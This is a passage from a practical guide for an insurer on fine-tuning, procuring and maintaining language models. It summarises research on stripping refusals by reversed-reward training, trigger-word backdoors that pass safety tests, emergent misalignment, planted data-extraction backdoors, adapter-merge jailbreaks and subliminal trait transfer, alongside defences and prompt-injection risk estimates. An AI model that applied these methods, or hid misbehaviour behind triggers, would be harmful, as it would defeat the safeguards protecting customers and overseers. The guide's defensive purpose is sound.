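| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 55.8 → 50.9 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 | 16.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.0 → 64.7 | 62.3 → 60.1 | 46.4 → 26.3 | 31.2 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 64.6 → 66.0 | 74.9 → 66.6 | 35.1 → 31.3 | 36.5 → 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 55.0 → 52.7 | 66.5 → 66.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 | 51.4 → 43.0 |

The clearest loss is in general ability, which fell in all four families. Safety improved in some cases and worsened in others. Much of the drop in the first row comes from one unusual model, the pretrained-only Llama, which never had the parent's safety training. Excluding it reduces the average loss on harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the loss on cyber misuse from 4.8 points to 0.6.

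Derivatives also vary widely around these averages. One Llama derivative lost 14 points on harmful requests and 30 on cyber misuse, while another gained 6 and 12 points on the same measures. A Qwen model that its publisher had trained to call tools became 18 points better at resisting harmful requests but 30 points worse at accepting harmless ones. That is a poor trade-off for a claims department. Testing was necessary because the publishers' descriptions did not reliably indicate these changes.

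These scores are rough. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. A Llama derivative whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below its parent on harmful requests, which suggests that the parent did not refuse many of them either. Han and Takahashi also picked well-documented models and included some intentionally unsafe ones, so the averages do not describe public fine-tunes in general.

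### Removing refusals on purpose

Anyone who can train a model can remove its refusals, and doing so keeps getting easier. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft did this by training on a single request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. They used ordinary reinforcement learning but reversed the reward to favor harmful compliance. The model wrote several answers, another model scored how fully each complied and how harmful it was, and training reinforced the answers with above-average scores.

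The method worked on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before the attack and 93% after it, including many kinds of request unrelated to fake news. Its compliance rate rose from zero to between 91% and 96% on three other tests, but only to 46% on StrongREJECT, a stricter test on which it also started at zero. The study's headline average of 79% across all 15 models is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of ordinary ability the models kept.

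Most of GPT-OSS-20B's capability scores held steady or rose, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59. A buyer who tested only knowledge and mathematics would not have noticed a problem. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises teams to run safety tests alongside capability tests whenever they adapt a model.

A customer cannot do this to the insurer's model, but an employee with write access to the model's folder can. So can a contractor with access to the insurer's fine-tuning account, or the publisher of a derivative model that the insurer downloads. CAISI notes that its tests of GLM-5.2 measured resistance to prompts, so somebody with the weights could misuse the model at least as easily as the tests suggest.

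For the insurer, the loss would be moderate if the assistant had access to little data and could take few actions, since a fraudster who wants help with a forged invoice can already download an uncensored model. It would be more serious if the insurer relied on the model to protect customers by refusing certain requests, such as requests to profile them.

A saboteur can also hide the change. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three trigger words, and on 100 examples of proper refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the requests included the trigger words, the rate was 63.3%. The model would have passed a normal safety test, so the insurer also needs a record of who trained it and on what data.

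### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior unrelated to the training task. In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley and Daniel Tan fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The team called this emergent misalignment.

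The effect differs from a jailbreak because the altered model still refused most harmful requests. It also depended on the apparent intention behind the examples. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the same code did not produce the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to play a character who deceives people, and the model then played that character in other contexts.

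Later in 2025, a team led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. The financial example is relevant to an insurer whose archive contains letters that wrongly talked customers out of valid claims. A model trained on those letters might not only reproduce them but also misbehave on unrelated tasks, although nobody has tested that case.

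The evidence is mixed on whether further training can repair a misaligned model. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found only partial recovery in models that read images. In one example, extra training on harmless data reduced an answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55, but the answer was still judgmental and full of stereotypes. If the insurer finds such damage, it should go back to the original model and fix the training data.

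### What a fine-tuned model reveals about its records

Training makes a model more likely to produce the text in the records, and sometimes the model becomes able to repeat that text exactly, which is called memorisation. Repetition makes it much worse. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that language models produced a passage that occurred ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A claim with a dozen near-identical letters is therefore a greater risk than a dozen separate claims.

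Membership tests, which can reveal the examples in a prompt, also work on training records. One simple test compares the fine-tuned model with its parent:

score(x) = log P_tuned(x) − log P_parent(x)

If a letter's score is far above those of similar letters that the insurer never used, the insurer probably trained on it. The subtraction corrects for letters that are merely predictable, to which both models assign high probability. The attacker needs the probabilities that the models assign to the text, so this version works best for someone who has both sets of weights or a service that exposes those probabilities. The fact that a letter was in the training data may itself be sensitive. If the insurer trained a model only on suspected frauds, that fact would reveal whom the insurer suspected.

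*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher of an open model can plant a backdoor to steal the data other companies later use to fine-tune it. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user's question from its training data that begins with a given word. The backdoor survives when a company fine-tunes the model on private data, so the same instruction then makes the model repeat questions from that company's data.

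The researchers tested this attack on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker already knew which opening words occurred in the data. These words are not hard to guess, since 50,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset begin with only 797 different words.

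Some leakage happened without a backdoor. On one dataset, text extracted from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had an average match score of 14.4 with the real questions, compared with 43.3 for the backdoored version. The two versions scored about the same on a standard knowledge test, so a quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

The attacker in this study needs only enough access to the insurer's systems to send messages to the finished model and read its replies. A publisher could get that by taking out a home policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack depends on the model also being trained to predict users' questions. The formula at the start of this section counts only the replies, but some popular tools, including a version of Hugging Face's TRL library, train on the questions too by default.

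The insurer should therefore switch that setting off. The model is then no longer trained directly to reproduce customers' messages, but it is still trained to reproduce the replies, which often repeat the customer's name and loss. The researchers tried to prevent the theft by checking whether an ordinary instruction extracted data unusually well, training for longer and adding differential privacy, but none of these worked without making the model substantially less useful. Removing personal details before training is a surer protection, because the model cannot memorise details that are not in its training data.

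### Adapters made by strangers

Developers share adapters as freely as they share models, and often combine several, such as one for better summaries and another for tool use. Each adapter needs the same checks on its origin and files as a full model.

Li and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this habit. They trained a small adapter on 400 jailbreak examples, changing only the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A useful question-answering adapter changed the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Because the two adapters changed different weights, the researchers could merge them by simple arithmetic, with no further training.

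On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the merge cut the refusal rate from 99% to 9% on a set of 99 harmful requests, while accuracy on the useful task fell only from 73.4% to 72.5%. The same attack on a Llama model showed little, because that model had refused only 2% of the test requests before the merge. The insurer should test the exact combination of adapters it will run, since two that look safe separately could behave differently together. It should also avoid stacking adapters whose makers it cannot identify.

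### Synthetic records and the teacher behind them

To protect customers' privacy, the insurer might fine-tune on ten thousand invented claims letters written by a strong model instead of on real ones. The fine-tuned model (the student) can then pick up traits from the model that wrote the letters (the teacher), even when the letters seem unrelated to those traits.

In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le called this subliminal learning. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt that made it favour owls, and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out everything except plain numbers, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment passed between models in the same way. Models fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model gave harmful answers almost 10%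 of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on a shared origin. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the trait usually did not transfer. A simplified piece of mathematics shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ_T. Let the matrix J record how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student by

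Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying by Δ_T gives Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖J·Δ_T‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays put, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the same direction no longer means the same thing, and the argument fails.

The risk is highest when the insurer uses its own earlier fine-tune to write training letters for the next version, because the two models share a parent and the new one can pick up any flaw in the old one. The insurer can instead generate the letters with a teacher model from an unrelated family or with the unmodified parent. Text from an unrelated model can still be untrustworthy, because a teacher that openly writes bad advice will teach it to any student. The teacher's name and version belong in the bill of materials.

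### Training with a provider or in-house

Some developers fine-tune closed models for customers, who upload training data and get access to a private version of the model but not its weights. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because a customer can use that data to change the model's behaviour.

| | Provider's service | Insurer's own machines |
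|---|---|---|
| Custody | Provider stores the training file and the tuned model | Insurer stores both, plus every intermediate copy |
| Screening | Provider may check the data and the finished model | None, unless the insurer does it |
| Methods | Whatever settings the provider offers | Any, including the safety methods described below |
| Inspection | Questions and answers only | Weights and activations as well |
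| Who could remove refusals | Anyone with the fine-tuning account, subject to the provider's checks | Anyone who can write to the model's files |

Under OpenAI's data terms, fine-tuning requires OpenAI to store data. If an insurer fine-tuned a model on ten thousand letters, OpenAI would keep the training file until someone deleted it, even if the insurer had zero data retention for its everyday prompts. The insurer would have to delete the tuned model separately.

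Screening protects against some of these risks, but not all. In 2023, OpenAI's training-data checks missed all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. According to its fine-tuning guide, by 2025 OpenAI was testing each finished model across 13 safety categories and blocking any that failed. Testing the finished model is better than checking the data, because even harmless records can make a model less safe, but a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger can still pass. The insurer should ask which checks now apply to its chosen model and whether they might reject fire investigators' reports. It should also confirm that the provider offers fine-tuning for that model, because many newer models can't be fine-tuned.

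Local training suits an insurer that needs to keep the records in-house or control exactly how training works. It also makes the insurer responsible for every temporary copy. Training programs save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and a forgotten checkpoint may contain as much memorised text as the final version.

### What the defences recover

The simplest defence is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. When the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safe ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The safe examples lowered the rate in every test, but never to the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

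Adding more ordinary data is a weaker remedy. Wang and colleagues mixed 1,000 of their suspicious-looking examples with up to 2,000 ordinary ones about summarising conversations or solving arithmetic problems. In all but one mixture, the model still answered at least 79% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, though the answers were often less harmful.

Other methods change the training itself. SaLoRA keeps an adapter's updates away from directions in the weights that seem important for safety. Lisa alternates between learning the task and relearning safe behaviour. Both gave modest results in the tests by Li and colleagues, especially when the data contained harmful examples.

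A third group of methods repairs the model after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi's method, SDA, measures how the parent model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and uses the difference to build a small patch. Engineers can apply the patch without retraining the model and can remove it later. Han and Takahashi compared SDA with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the eight Llama derivatives.

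| Defence | Safety result without → with the defence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA, ordinary data | Refusals 95% → 99% (Llama) | Little left to recover |
| SaLoRA, 5% harmful data | Refusals 4% → 16% (Llama) | Most of the damage remains |
| Lisa, harmful data | Harmful answers 89.0% → 78.5% (Llama) | Task accuracy did not fall |
| SDA | Safety score 50.9 → 59.3 | Acceptance of harmless requests 30.0 → 27.9 |
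| RESTA | Safety score 50.9 → 56.7 | General ability 7.3 → 6.8 |
| SafetyLock | Safety score 50.9 → 56.6 | Acceptance of harmless requests 30.0 → 16.2; general ability 7.3 → 1.1 |

SDA raised the average safety score above the parent's 55.8, but a higher score doesn't mean the patch restored the parent's behavior. Three of the eight models became worse overall with the patch. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B derivatives, the safety score rose by 5.6 points while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6. The tests used fixed questions, so an attacker who adapts to a patched model may succeed more often. A patch is a reasonable way to keep a useful model running while the insurer trains a cleaner one, as long as someone tests the patched version on claims work.

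### A procedure for the claims assistant

1. **Ask whether training is necessary.** House style may need only four good examples in the prompt, and policy facts belong in the document store, where staff can correct them. The insurer should fine-tune only if its test set shows a gain that these methods cannot match.

2. **Clean the records.** Staff remove names, addresses, claim numbers and medical details, delete duplicates and near-duplicates, and discard letters that gave wrong or unfair advice. They set aside a few hundred letters that never enter training, to compare with those that do.

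3. **Send the inputs to the parent model.** If it refuses more than a handful, a claims specialist reviews those records. The insurer can drop the ones it does not need, or rewrite them so that the legitimate purpose is plain.

4. **Add safety examples.** These should include requests the assistant must refuse and similar ones it must answer, such as a fraudster's question about staging a leak and an investigator's question about recognising one. Refusals alone could teach it to turn away honest customers.

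5. **Train gently.** Engineers start with one pass through the data and a low learning rate, count only the replies in the training formula, and save the settings with the model's hash.

6. **Retest against the parent.** The tuned model and its parent face the same attacks, the same ordinary jobs and some general questions far from insurance, which may reveal emergent misalignment. The attacks should include new ones aimed at the tuned model. Engineers also prompt it with the openings of training letters and of the letters they set aside. If it completes the training letters much more accurately, it has memorised them.

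7. **Restrict access.** Only a few people should be able to start a training job, and a second person should approve each release. The insurer should treat the tuned weights and adapters as confidential customer data, hide token probabilities from users, and limit how many requests one account can send, since extracting thousands of records takes thousands of attempts.

The insurer should also keep the unmodified parent model and the cleaned dataset. If a customer later has the right to have her letter removed, or a batch of records turns out to be poisoned, its engineers can retrain from the parent without that data. If the fine-tuning used an adapter, they can disable it in the meantime and use the parent model with a few examples in the prompt.

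## Making the decision and keeping it valid

The insurer now has contract terms, an origin record, scan results and attack rates for the models on its shortlist. Some findings should rule a model out whatever its other merits, and the rest are matters of degree. The insurer should apply the disqualifying conditions first, then compare the remaining models in detail.

### Conditions that rule a model out

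The insurer should set a pass-or-fail condition for a weakness that its own safeguards cannot contain and that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. It should write these conditions before it sees any test results, because a team that has spent a month working with a model it favours will find reasons to relax them.

Suppose the insurer is choosing among three invented candidates. Candidate A is a closed model that the insurer would use through its developer's service. Candidate B is an open-weight model from a well-known publisher, run by a cloud host. Candidate C is a fine-tuned version of B that an anonymous account has uploaded to a public library and advertises as an expert writer of insurance letters. The insurer would run C on its own servers.

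| Condition | A: closed service | B: hosted open-weight | C: unsigned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable terms for claims data | Pass | Pass | Pass: data stays in-house |
| A known maker who answers for the model | Pass: developer named in the contract | Pass: files match the publisher's signature | **Fail**: anonymous maker, no training records |
| No legal bar | Pass | Pass | Unclear: B's licence may restrict modified copies |
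| No other customer's file revealed in attack tests | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

For the legal condition, Cooley advises companies to read the licence and check for export controls and other trade restrictions on the model or its developer.

C fails because nobody identifiable vouches for its files or can say what went into its training. The missing signature alone would not rule it out. If a known publisher had released C unsigned, the insurer could record that as an open risk with a named owner. Comparing C's weights with B's could confirm that C descends from B, but it could not rule out that the uploader added something harmful. If the insurer wants what C offers, it can fine-tune B itself.

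### How a weighted total hides a fatal weakness

Many procurement teams score each candidate out of 10 on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. If the insurer had skipped the conditions and done this, it might have produced the following table.

| Criterion (weight) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of letters (30%) | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Cost (20%) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
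| Resistance to attack (20%) | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Data protection (15%) | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Origin (15%) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | **7.55** | **7.20** | **7.75** |

C wins even though it scores 1 out of 10 for origin. A criterion with a weight of 15% can't lower a candidate's total by more than 1.5 points, however serious the weakness, and C makes up for that with its low price. The total also treats the scores as independent. C's 7 for resisting attack came from tests that a backdoored model would be built to pass, so the doubt about its origin applies to that score too.

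Once C is ruled out, the insurer can safely use a weighted total to trade off quality against cost. For security, estimating how many attacks would succeed is a better method.

### Estimating successful attacks

The expected number of successful injections in a year is

documents × hostile share × attack success rate × share that approval misses

Suppose the assistant reads 200,000 outside documents a year and one in 10,000 contains an attack, which makes 20 attacks a year. In the insurer's tests, attacks succeed 2% of the time against model A and 20% against model B. A claims handler who approves every action and reply stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model.

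| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | 0.4 | 4 |
| With approval | 0.04 | 0.4 |

B with approval therefore matches A without approval. An expected 0.4 successes a year means about two every five years, or a 33% chance of at least one in any given year. The chance is 99% for B without approval.

These inputs are invented, and the hostile share is the hardest to estimate. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks security risks in language-model applications, puts prompt injection first. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the insurer still has no reliable base rate.

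Fortunately, the hostile share does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies both sides equally. The other inputs do.

| Assumption changed | A without approval | B with approval | Fewer successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | Equal |
| One document in 1,000 is hostile | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| Approval stops only 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |
| Approval stops 95% | 0.4 | 0.2 | B |
| A's true attack rate is 5% | 1.0 | 0.4 | B |
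| B's true attack rate is 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |

B with approval is safer than A if handlers miss less than 10% of attacks, which is A's attack rate divided by B's. The insurer can measure the miss rate by slipping fake hostile documents into the handlers' normal work. Fifty documents would be too few to decide. If handlers stopped 45 of them, the true share stopped could still be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, and B with approval is safer only above 90%.

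If both models require human approval, A nearly always remains safer, but B can be safer because an attack subtle enough to fool A may also fool a person. If handlers stopped 95% of the attacks that fooled B but only 40% of those that fooled A, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.2 for B and 0.24 for A.

### What approval costs

If a handler spends one minute on each of 200,000 documents a year, approval takes about 3,300 hours and costs about £100,000 at £30 an hour. Approval prevents 3.6 successful attacks a year on B, so it pays for itself if the average successful attack would cost the insurer more than about £28,000. On A it prevents only 0.36 a year, so the break-even figure is about £278,000.

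Theft under the assistant's £500 payment limit is far below either figure. Four thefts a year would cost £2,000. Exposing customers' medical details might well cost more than £28,000, so the insurer should do this calculation separately for each harm on its test plan. It can also require approval only for payments to new accounts and messages containing personal data. If one document in 20 leads to either, checking those cases costs about £5,000.

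On these figures, the insurer should choose A and have handlers approve the narrow set of risky actions. B with full approval would only match A without any approval, so B makes sense only if A costs over £100,000 more a year to run. But B passed every condition, so it is a good replacement if A becomes unavailable.

### How the ranking shifts when the application grows

**Retrieval** can make the assistant read the same hostile document many times, rather than once as assumed. If an attacker gets a page into the shared store and the search returns it for 300 questions a year, the expected number of affected answers is 6 with A and 60 with B. The real results would probably be more extreme, since a page that works once tends to work again.

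A's advantage could disappear if the page contains a false fact and no instruction, because a low injection rate is weak evidence of how a model handles planted falsehoods. In that case, controlling the document store matters more than the choice of model. The insurer can use Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue to help list the risks that retrieval adds. It covers 41 risks and 72 countermeasures, and filters the risks by six properties of the application, such as whether it is open to the internet.

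**Fine-tuning** requires checking the pass-or-fail conditions again. A's developer may not offer it, or may need to store the training letters. B can be fine-tuned, but the 20% attack success rate no longer applies to the tuned model. If the rate rises to 30%, B with approval has 0.6 expected successful attacks, more than A.

**Raising the payment limit** increases both the cost of a successful attack and the temptation to attack. Suppose the insurer raises the limit for unapproved payments from £500 to £5,000, and the hostile share rises to one in 2,000. Without approval, A then suffers two successful attacks a year. If each takes the full limit, the expected theft rises fiftyfold, from £200 to £10,000. B with approval also suffers two successful attacks, so the ranking doesn't change.

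Limiting payments to verified accounts prevents more theft than choosing either model. Few injections can then send money to a thief, so the difference between a 2% and a 20% injection success rate matters little for that harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends designing the whole system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions.

### The frameworks an auditor will ask about

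*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, sets out NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the institute's general AI framework of January 2023. Both are voluntary, so an auditor would use the profile as a checklist of risks. OWASP's list is also voluntary, and its current edition dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories in order. The insurer's evidence fits the profile and OWASP's list roughly as follows.

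| Evidence | Risk in the NIST profile | Rank and category in the OWASP list |
|---|---|---|
| Data terms and deletion tests | Data privacy | 2. Sensitive information disclosure |
| Origin record, hashes and scans | Value chain and component integration | 4. Supply chain; 5. Data and model poisoning |
| Attack tests | Information security | 1. Prompt injection; 8. Hidden context exposure |
| Permissions, payment limits and approval records | Human-AI configuration | 3. Excessive agency; 10. Improper output handling |
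| Controls on the document store | Information integrity | 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Checks for false answers | Confabulation | 7. Misinformation |
| Limits on requests and spending | Information security | 6. Unbounded consumption |

A supplier's compliance table may still follow the 2025 edition, in which excessive agency ranked sixth and unbounded consumption tenth. The insurer should ask which edition a supplier means before comparing numbers. A British auditor may also mention CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write it. The guidance is for organisations running AI systems that others developed.

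The EU AI Act is law, and it can apply to a British insurer whose AI assistant serves customers in the EU. It regulates models and applications separately, and a company that modifies either can take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the party mainly responsible.

The European Commission (2025) says that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Training computing is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. Fine-tuning a whole model doesn't change its size, so the insurer can compare just the amounts of text. Ten thousand letters of 1,000 tokens each make 10 million tokens, about two millionths of the 5.9 trillion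 used to pretrain Olmo 3. The insurer would need around two billion such letters to reach a third. The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the test and says it may change its approach.

For applications, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not claims management, even for health policies. A home-claims assistant therefore falls outside this category. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* adds that a life or health pricing system remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud.

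The position would change if the insurer reused the assistant to assess applicants for life cover. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly said that customers may not use its system for high-risk purposes. The insurer should check A's terms for such a statement before planning the project. The rules for these uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

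Even a supplier's upgrade can raise legal questions in a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one and noticeably changes the system's accuracy. This may count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment, depending partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. A provider that expects to change models should therefore describe the planned changes at the start.

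### Knowing which version is running

The insurer's test results describe one version of a model, and the provider can replace that version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, although the model's name stayed the same. Much of the fall came from formatting, because the later version tended to put extra marks around its code. A person would delete them, but they broke any software that ran the reply directly. A safety filter that expects a model's answer in a fixed format could fail in the same way.

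Providers usually offer both an alias, which is a general name that moves to newer versions, and a dated name that is meant to stay fixed. Using the dated name is called pinning. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 but has switched the model behind it several times. All nine developers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently referred to.

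None of the nine let outsiders verify that the model answering requests was the one in its published safety tests. Candidate B's host may be no more open. Six of the seven hosts met three of the study's four transparency criteria. Most of the gaps were failures to disclose compression and changes to the original model.

Pinning does not prevent every change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider may alter its hardware or software, or modify a model to block a new jailbreak. The paper describes an inexpensive way for customers to detect changes. Software regularly sends the model a single token, requests a single token back and records the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. A statistical comparison with earlier readings detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method requires a service that reveals those probabilities, and only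 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

### Testing an update

An alarm of this kind shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. For that, the insurer needs a regression set, a fixed collection of requests that it reruns after every change. The ordinary jobs and scored attack scenarios from its test plan will do. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set each time, since customers and attackers do not keep sending last year's documents. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

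D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or approving a payment. If the two versions differ on 15 of 500 requests, D is 3%, and a handler can read all 15. Comparing totals could miss the change, because both versions might send 60 cases to a person but not the same 60. Outcomes also vary from run to run, so the engineers should first run the old version twice to see how often its outcomes differ.

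A low D is not enough to approve an update. If both versions answer a question about flood cover but the new one gets the excess wrong, the outcome is "answer" both times and D does not count the error, so the claims team still has to mark the answers.

*AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, because nobody can tell which change caused a fault. Engineers who want to improve the prompt while changing the model should first test the new model with the old prompt, then revise the prompt. The paper also recommends running regression tests continuously. In its hypothetical example, a travel assistant starts to ignore an instruction to list non-stop flights first, but the software reports no error and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern.

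| Event | What the insurer reruns |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an unexplained alarm | Regression set, then the full attack tests |
| New host, precision, filter or reasoning setting | Attack tests and ordinary jobs |
| New prompt or examples | Regression set, and attacks on the rules that changed |
| New document source or embedding model | Permission tests and planted-document tests |
| New fine-tune or adapter | All tests, compared with the parent model |
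| New tool or higher payment limit | Expected-loss estimate, and attacks aimed at the new action |
| Newly published attack, or an incident at the insurer | That attack, with variations |
| Three months without any of these | Attack tests, with new attacks added |

The insurer should also check the systems that depend on the model's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where a routine update to one system's risk scores could disrupt a ward monitor that uses those scores to set its alarms, even though nobody had changed the monitor. If the insurer's fraud team uses the claims assistant's summaries, the insurer should test the fraud system whenever the assistant is updated.

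### When a model retires

Providers eventually switch off old versions, even pinned ones. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that had moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median for all moves, counting early ones, was 39 days after it. Not all of the late projects had broken. In a hand-checked sample, 40% of the late changes repaired a fault in a live application, and many others mentioned no fault. GitHub also hosts many hobby projects, so a well-run insurer should do better than these figures.

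The length of notice made a large difference. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of the moves came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Part of that difference may be because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which developers had to plan for. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, so a claims department has good reason to avoid preview models.

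In some projects, the failure went unnoticed because the software caught the error from the missing model and carried on. One dog-identification app answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. At the insurer, a fraud check that treats a missing answer as "no fraud found" would approve every claim. Any security check should stop the process when its model does not respond.

Kim also found that developers had to add a median of 6 lines of code to applications that used only prompts, 155 to those with retrieval and 693 to those with a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned applications needed the most because tuning does not carry over to the new model. Projects that already sent requests through a gateway were no more likely to switch on time than the others, so a company that buys a gateway still needs a plan for switching.

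### Contract terms and a rehearsed replacement

The insurer should ask A's developer for a pinned version, at least six months' notice of its retirement, and a period when both the old and new versions run. Notices should go to a shared mailbox. Kim found that some project teams learned of a retirement only from error messages, because the warning had gone to the contractor who set up the account.

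The contract can let the provider make emergency security changes immediately if it reports them within a day or so, because waiting six months would leave a dangerous vulnerability open. The contract should also permit the insurer to run its own attack tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or might discourage outside evaluation.

The contract should define which incidents the provider must report, including unauthorised access to prompts, one customer's data reaching another, and altered model files. It should also cover serious flaws that the provider has already fixed, because customers may need to check their own logs for earlier attacks. UK law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a reportable data breach to tell the regulator, so the provider's first notice must identify the affected accounts and dates. The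 provider should also preserve the relevant logs and name a contact who can be reached by phone at night. With B, the host has to make these promises, because the insurer has no contract with the model's publisher.

B stays ready as the replacement, with its own prompt, filters and current test results. Twice a year, the engineers should switch a copy of the assistant to B, run the regression set and time the exercise. Because attacks succeed ten times as often against B, the engineers must also turn on full approval when they switch, which brings the expected number of successful attacks back to A's level. Approving about 550 documents a day at a minute each takes about nine hours of handlers' time, so the claims manager needs to know in advance who will do it.
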